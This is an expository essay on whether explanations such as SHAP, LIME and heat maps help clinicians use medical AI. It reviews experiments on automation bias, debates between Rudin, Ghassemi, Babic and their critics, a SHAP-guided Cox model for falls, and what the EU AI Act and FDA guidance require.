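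In a thesis on COVID-19 patients, Orlowska showed clinicians SHAP charts and two other kinds of explanation for a model's advice on whether to admit patients or send them home. The clinicians followed the advice 86% of the time, although only 50% of the predictions were correct. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted about 72% of the wrong ones. But these figures cover all three explanations and include no comparison with unexplained advice, so they can't show that SHAP caused the over-reliance. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a paper from the same project, involved ten clinicians and warns against generalising from so few.

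An explanation's format can affect people's opinions of it more than the method behind it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with occlusion among members of the public and medical students, who said they understood and trusted the occlusion explanations more. Once format was taken into account, however, only the occlusion explanations written as text beat the SHAP charts. The participants apparently preferred text to charts, so a survey that compares two attribution methods in different formats may be poor evidence about the methods.

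Ratings of LIME have similar limits. The 2026 review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise saw explanations from LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation or counterfactual images, which are images altered to change the model's prediction. The counterfactuals scored best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. These ratings are a reason to test counterfactuals on clinicians, but they are not evidence of better diagnoses.

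### Why the results differ

An explanation that makes clinicians more willing to follow AI advice will improve their decisions when the advice is good and worsen them when it is bad. Gaube and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found a considerable benefit when the advice was correct. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which explanations did not protect clinicians against deliberately poor recommendations. They also cite a study of 50 general practitioners, only 10% of whom disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

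Readers also need something in the explanation that they can check. Unlike attributions, the factory workers' heat maps marked the places where a circuit board differed from boards without faults. The workers also had a picture of a faultless board beside them, so they could look at a marked spot and see whether a component was missing. This may be why the maps helped them catch the AI's errors. Radiologists can look for a lesion in a highlighted area too, but they have no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs for comparison. If the network has missed a lesion, its heat map may not highlight that area.

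An explanation that points to a location is more useful to someone who doesn't already know where to look. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, annotations in the experiment by Gaube's team significantly improved the X-ray readings of internal medicine and emergency physicians. Radiologists improved only slightly, and not significantly. These results may not apply to Grad-CAM or LIME, because an annotation can mark the diseased area more precisely than a computed heat map. Senoner and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier work that used experts' annotations in place of real AI explanations.

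A bar chart for tabular data gives a doctor less to check. She can confirm that the patient's blood pressure is low, but the patient's record already showed that. The chart adds that low blood pressure raised the model's estimate by 12 points, and she can't confirm or refute that number at the bedside.

Written explanations from language models can contain medical arguments that a doctor can compare with the evidence, but they can also persuade people of something false. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) studies how the format of these explanations affects physicians' diagnoses. In another experiment, primary care physicians and lay people diagnosed skin lesions using AI predictions, some accompanied by language-model text or images of similar cases. DHInsights, a health-technology publication, reports that adding an explanation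 could do more harm than good in some situations. Neither study tests feature attributions.

Readers can fill gaps in an explanation with their own medical knowledge. Clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* favoured explanations that fitted how they already thought about a case. One doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth". Some said a plausible explanation could make them reconsider their view. Both responses depend on whether the explanation sounds medically right, which is a poor test of whether the prediction is correct.

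Suppose a patient has low blood pressure because of internal bleeding, and the sepsis model estimates a high risk of sepsis. The bar chart correctly shows that low blood pressure raised the estimate. A doctor who knows that sepsis lowers blood pressure may find this convincing, although bleeding would produce the same bar. The doctor has supplied the medical reason, and nothing in the chart contradicts it.

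Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which "placebic" explanations, which gave no insight into a recommendation, produced about as much self-reported trust as real ones. They also cite evidence that post hoc explanations sometimes increased automation bias. However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' combined rate of accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review found that over-reliance was a particular risk when explanations seemed highly reassuring or time was short.

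Hatherley and colleagues suggest making clinicians wait 30 seconds or record their own judgment before they see the AI's output. In the bleeding example, the doctor would have to consider the causes of low blood pressure before reading the word "sepsis". This could help even if the alert came with no explanation, so an experiment would need to test the delay and the explanation separately to find out which prevented errors.

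## Should medical AI be required to explain itself?

In experiments with clinicians, explanations sometimes improved decisions but often made no clear difference, so the results don't settle what regulators should require. Regulators deciding which systems hospitals may use could require a post hoc explanation for every black box, allow only models that people can interpret, or demand evidence that a system works, whether or not people can interpret it. The best-known critics oppose requiring post hoc explanations but disagree about what to require instead.

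### The reason that a heat map leaves out

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current methods are unlikely to help a doctor decide about an individual patient. A heat map shows where the network found its evidence but not what it found there, so the doctor has to supply the reason. Communications of the ACM's *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?* reports an observation by Ghassemi and colleagues that people tend to assume the AI relied on whatever they themselves would have found most important. The explanation then seems sensible whether the prediction is right or wrong, so it can't help the doctor tell the difference.

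Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend testing models thoroughly, both on new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data (internal validation) and on patients from elsewhere (external validation). They advise against making explanations a condition of clinical use but don't reject them altogether. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit and monitor AI systems. An auditor can compare many predictions and rerun the model, whereas a doctor usually sees a single explanation and has little time to check it.

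Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that this criticism applies mostly to images, because a pixel means nothing by itself, while a column labelled "glucose" does. If a chart shows that the model gave no weight to a laboratory result that worries the doctor, she has a reason to doubt the prediction.

The reply is only partly convincing. The doctor knows what "glucose" means, but she still has to guess why it affected the output. A score of zero can also mislead her. In the sepsis chart, the second blood pressure reading scored zero because the model had already used the first. A doctor who concluded that the model had not used the patient's low blood pressure would be wrong.

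### "Ersatz understanding"

Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), question whether post hoc explanations give doctors any real understanding. The black box still makes the prediction, and a separate algorithm then produces reasons that may not be the actual ones. A doctor who reads them may believe she understands the model when she doesn't. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding".

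Hatherley and colleagues reply that a doctor can benefit from functional understanding, which is the ability to predict how a model's output will change when its inputs change. This ability doesn't require knowledge of the model's inner workings. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved it. They add that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, so an approximation can be useful too.

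This defence works only for explanations that improve such predictions. SHAP scores don't reliably do so, as the ward's model showed. A hospital could test any method by showing doctors its explanations and asking them to predict the model's output for altered records.

Babic and colleagues suggest letting doctors request outputs for different inputs, which could give them this understanding without any approximation. A doctor could enter a normal blood pressure and see the estimate fall from 70% to 20%. Both critics and defenders of explanations have reason to welcome such a tool. But it wouldn't show the effect of treating the patient, because the doctor would only be editing the record.

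Babic and colleagues also object that a tiny change to an image can produce a very different explanation, which would make a doctor doubt the system. This is a practical problem, but not always a fault in the method. Fokkema and colleagues proved that if scores show people how to change a decision, they must sometimes change sharply between nearly identical cases.

Their objection about accountability is harder to answer. After a mistake, investigators need to know what the model computed, and an approximation may mislead them. Hatherley and colleagues recommend combining post hoc explanations with "institutional explanations", which cover how the developers designed the system, what they did to avoid bias and why anyone should trust them. An investigator could learn a lot from this information, but it would be just as useful without an attribution chart, so it does little to justify using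 one.

Hatherley and colleagues also ask why post hoc explanations should meet a higher standard than human ones. Doctors' explanations can be biased and often don't match how the doctors reached their judgments, yet colleagues rely on them. Some clinicians quoted in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interview studies, made the same comparison, including one who said, "We work in a complete black box".

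The comparison is a good argument against banning all unexplained AI, but it doesn't show that misleading explanations are harmless. Colleagues can question a doctor further, and her mistakes mostly affect her own patients, whereas one model can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals. The review also found that clinicians considered explanations especially important when the AI disagreed with them. In those cases an explanation is most likely to change a decision, for better or worse.

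### Must an explanation be wrong?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that post hoc "explanations must be wrong". She reasons that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be the same model in a readable form, so we could discard the black box, and that if we still need the black box, the explanation must differ from it somewhere.

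The argument works against explanations meant to imitate a model, such as the linear surrogate for the ward's model, which was wrong because it couldn't reproduce the interaction. But an explanation can also be a single fact about the model. "Entering a normal blood pressure lowers this estimate from 70% to 20%" is completely accurate, although nobody could reconstruct the model from it. A correctly computed SHAP score is also a true statement about the model's average outputs, but readers mistake it for a different statement. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which would make the mistake less likely.

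An explanation may imitate a model's outputs almost perfectly and still misdescribe how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a linear model could use race to imitate a system that uses only those two. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through these correlations.

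Rudin also argues that if a tenth of explanations are wrong, we can't trust any of them, or the black box itself. This goes too far because, as Cinà and colleagues point out, every technology sometimes fails, and doctors use many tests that are wrong more than a tenth of the time. But doctors know the error rates of those tests and can often confirm a result with another test. They seldom find out that an explanation was wrong, so they have little chance to learn how far to trust explanations.

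### Models that people can read

Rudin's solution is to use a model that needs no separate explanation, such as a short list of rules or a checklist that adds up points. To find one, an algorithm can minimise

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model,

where the size might be the number of rules and λ is the price of each rule. Suppose λ = 0.01. A list of five rules that misclassifies 12% of cases costs 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17. A list of eight rules that misclassifies 10% costs 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18, so the algorithm prefers the shorter one. An extra rule has to reduce the errors by at least one percentage point to be worth including.

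Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items of information. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

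Short models also lead to fewer clerical mistakes. If staff enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, 73% of forms with 130 items contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three items.

A readable model can also lead to better data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The researchers improved the predictions much more by interpreting the results to find and correct mistakes in the data. Comparing algorithms on a fixed data set would miss this benefit.

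These examples don't show that a readable model can always match a black box. In the pneumonia project of the 1990s, neural networks were clearly more accurate than logistic regression. Matching a black box is even harder with images, because a single pixel isn't a meaningful feature. Babic and colleagues warn that a rule allowing only models that simple explanations can approximate might reduce accuracy in image recognition and genetics. Rudin thinks that even image classifiers can include some readable parts without losing accuracy, but acknowledges that good readable models take more computation and expertise to build.

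Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. Under a weaker version of the rule, companies that introduced a black box would have to report how accurate readable models were on the same task. Hospitals could then judge whether any extra accuracy was worth the loss of readability. The weaker rule seems easier to enforce, because a regulator can check a reported comparison but can't easily prove that nobody could build an equally accurate readable model.

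Babic and colleagues would accept a less accurate model for some decisions so that people can read it. They imagine a system that predicts kidney damage to decide which patients get scarce dialysis machines. Patients have a claim to know the rules in advance, and an approximation produced afterwards wouldn't give them that. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, also considers readable design the most promising way to deal with black boxes in medicine, ahead of post hoc explanations and relying on a system's track record alone.

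### Readable models can be misread

Someone can read every number in a simple model and still misunderstand what it means. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a two-feature example. Suppose one sensor records x₁ = s + d, where s is the signal we want and d is a disturbance. A second sensor records only the disturbance, so x₂ = d. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly, with weights of 1 and −1. These weights make the sensors look equally important, although the second contains no information about the signal by itself. The model uses it only to remove the disturbance, like breakfast in the diabetes example.

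*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its training data arose. In medicine, the usual mistake is to treat every coefficient in a regression as a causal effect, even if the researchers designed the regression for another purpose. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) compares its warnings about prediction models with this mistake, known as the "Table 2 fallacy". It warns that people can misread feature importance in the same way, and that more data or more flexible algorithms won't remove the problem.

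*Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* (2024) goes further and argues that we should treat linear regression as complex when judging explainability, mainly because its coefficients are hard to interpret when the features are correlated. But a user can still calculate by hand exactly how a linear model's output responds to any change in the record, which isn't possible for a large neural network. A readable model therefore shows an engineer how the model behaves, but it doesn't tell a doctor what a treatment would do.

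Explanations are still valuable, since readable models exposed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia project. Post hoc attributions could have revealed the same pattern in a neural network, but they would have left more doubt about whether other patterns were hidden.

Developers can also build causal knowledge into a readable model. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026), models that used a spurious association predicted test data well but were inaccurate on what-if questions. When the researchers restricted each model to the causes shown in a causal graph, the fitted equations contained nearly all the terms in the equations that generated the data, though with different coefficients. This worked because the researchers knew the causal graph, and hospitals usually don't.

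People can miss a readable model's mistakes too. In the 2020 talk, Ghassemi discussed *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see a model's formula. Rudin's case for readable models is therefore stronger for developers and auditors, who have time to study a formula, than for a doctor with a patient waiting.

### The comparison with drugs

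Doctors prescribe some drugs, such as lithium for bipolar disorder, without fully knowing how they work. They do so because trials have shown that patients who take these drugs do better. Babic and colleagues think medical AI should earn trust similarly. Many doctors don't know the details of a drug's trials, but they know that experts at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have examined the evidence.

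Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals don't treat every technology like a drug. Only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because they need to know enough about it to prevent certain failures. AI systems also have failures of their own. A pill has the same ingredients wherever a doctor prescribes it, but an AI system can become unreliable when the input data change, as the pneumonia network did when researchers tested it on X-rays from another hospital.

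The drug comparison also sets a higher standard than many AI systems have met. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who get the drug. The equivalent for AI is a trial in which some clinicians use the system and others don't. Babic and colleagues note that most AI devices had reached the US market by showing "substantial equivalence" to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. Anyone who uses the comparison to defend black boxes should therefore want many more trials.

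Testing a model's accuracy doesn't show whether it will help the people who use it. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a black-box system that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to cardiac arrests. On recorded calls, it identified more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts didn't recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those without them. Hildt suggests that they may have ignored the alerts partly because the system gave no reasons, though no study has tested this. The system's many false alarms are another possible cause, and explanations wouldn't have reduced them.

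Accuracy tests can also miss a dangerous causal mistake. The pneumonia model would have passed external validation at any hospital that sent asthmatic patients to intensive care, because asthma would have predicted survival there too. In the invented example, sending asthmatic patients home would raise overall mortality from 10.7% to 12.4% if the system changed nothing else. A trial could detect that difference, but it would need about 5,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of doing so, and about 94 extra patients would die in the group that used the system.

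A trial's safety board might stop it sooner, but finding the mistake before the trial began would be better. Cinà and colleagues recommend that developers use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before testing them on patients. They also say developers don't have to choose between explaining a model and evaluating it. They agree with the critics that explanations generally aren't evidence of causal effects, and say an explanation has a causal interpretation only if the model itself is causal.

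The two sides are closer on policy than their papers' titles suggest. Cinà and colleagues concede that explanation methods may not be mature enough for guidelines to make them a hard requirement. They would let developers choose a method and ask them to justify the choice. Babic and colleagues oppose requiring explanations but would let researchers use them to generate hypotheses and improve systems.

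The case for requiring an attribution chart with every prediction is therefore weak. Regulators have better reasons to require trials of high-risk systems and a comparison with the best interpretable model, and to expect developers to check for implausible patterns before a trial starts.

### SHAP as a design tool

Developers can also use attributions to build a readable model, so that clinicians never have to interpret the attributions. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) did this to predict the risk of a fall or related injury within a year. They used the records of 220,341 people aged 50 or over in Lothian, Scotland, 8,489 of whom had such an event.

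The readable model was a Cox model, a standard tool in medical statistics. It has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d),

where h(t) is a person's rate of falls at time t and h₀(t) is a baseline rate. If a past stroke had a coefficient of 0.4, for example, it would multiply the rate by e^0.4, or about 1.5. Such a model is easy to read, but its designer has to decide which features to include, which ones need a curve instead of a straight line, and which ones interact.

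Yan and Tsaftaris trained a black box made of many decision trees, explained it with SHAP, and turned the SHAP scores into recommendations for the Cox model. They removed 15 of the 59 features, added curves for age, frailty, body mass index and local deprivation, and let age interact with four other features. They compared the redesigned model with an ordinary Cox model on patients held back from training. Their main measure was the C-index, the chance that a model correctly predicts which of two patients falls first, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

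| | Ordinary Cox model | Cox model designed with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| C-index, 59 candidate features | 0.715 | 0.719 |
| Fitted numbers, 59 candidate features | 73 | 70 |
| C-index, 409 candidate features | 0.713 | 0.722 |
| Fitted numbers, 409 candidate features | 423 | 129 |

With 59 features, the gain of 0.004 is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.007), but it is too small to matter much to a patient. The method was more useful with 409 features, where it cut the model to less than a third of its size and made it slightly more accurate. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too similar, improved from 0.846 to 0.952.

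This use avoids most of the dispute about faithfulness. If SHAP had misled the researchers, the redesigned model would probably have done worse on the held-back patients, and they would have noticed. But those patients came from the same region as the others, so the test doesn't show how the model would perform elsewhere. The coefficients also aren't causal effects. For example, the model includes loop diuretics, which doctors often prescribe for heart failure, and heart failure itself might raise the risk of falls.

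### What European law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The developers' instructions must also describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Developers can choose how to make the output understandable.

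The other duty is to the people affected. The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) applies when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation, but not the software's developer, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

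Article 86 covers only AI systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include software that sorts emergency calls or decides the urgency of emergency patients. Most diagnostic software is instead high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. If a network misreads a patient's X-ray, the patient would therefore usually have no right to an explanation under Article 86, but a caller might have one if a system ranked their emergency as less urgent.

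These duties now start later than planned because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The obligations for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The National Law Review confirms that the later date covers medical devices. It is less clear whether people can use the right in Article 86 sooner, because it is in a different chapter from the main duties on high-risk systems.

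The rules for devices may change again. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) suggested simplifying the law on medical devices and amending Annex I of the AI Act, the list of product laws that brings medical devices under the Act.

### What the FDA requires

Under a 2016 US law, some software that supports clinical decisions doesn't count as a medical device, so its developer doesn't need the FDA's permission to sell it. One condition, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that health professionals must be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. If the software fails a condition, the developer can still apply to sell it as a device, and the FDA has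 authorised many black boxes this way.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption. Adding a heat map to an X-ray classifier therefore doesn't free it from regulation. The sepsis alert uses tabular data, but it might not qualify either. According to the National Law Review, when the FDA judges whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, it considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is.

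The FDA's current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. These disclosures are more like the institutional explanations that Hatherley and colleagues recommend than a SHAP chart.

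In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles recommend telling users about a device's intended use, development and performance, and about the logic behind its outputs when that information is available. They are advisory, so a developer can still sell an authorised device whose logic nobody can explain.

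None of these European or American texts requires LIME, SHAP, heat maps or a causal explanation. Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance avoids mentioning specific kinds of model. This lets developers adopt better methods without waiting for new laws, but it also leaves the quality of an explanation largely undefined. Rudin pointed out in 2018 that the EU's data protection law didn't make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The phrase "clear and meaningful" in Article 86 doesn't settle this either, because an explanation can be easy to understand and still misdescribe what the model computed.
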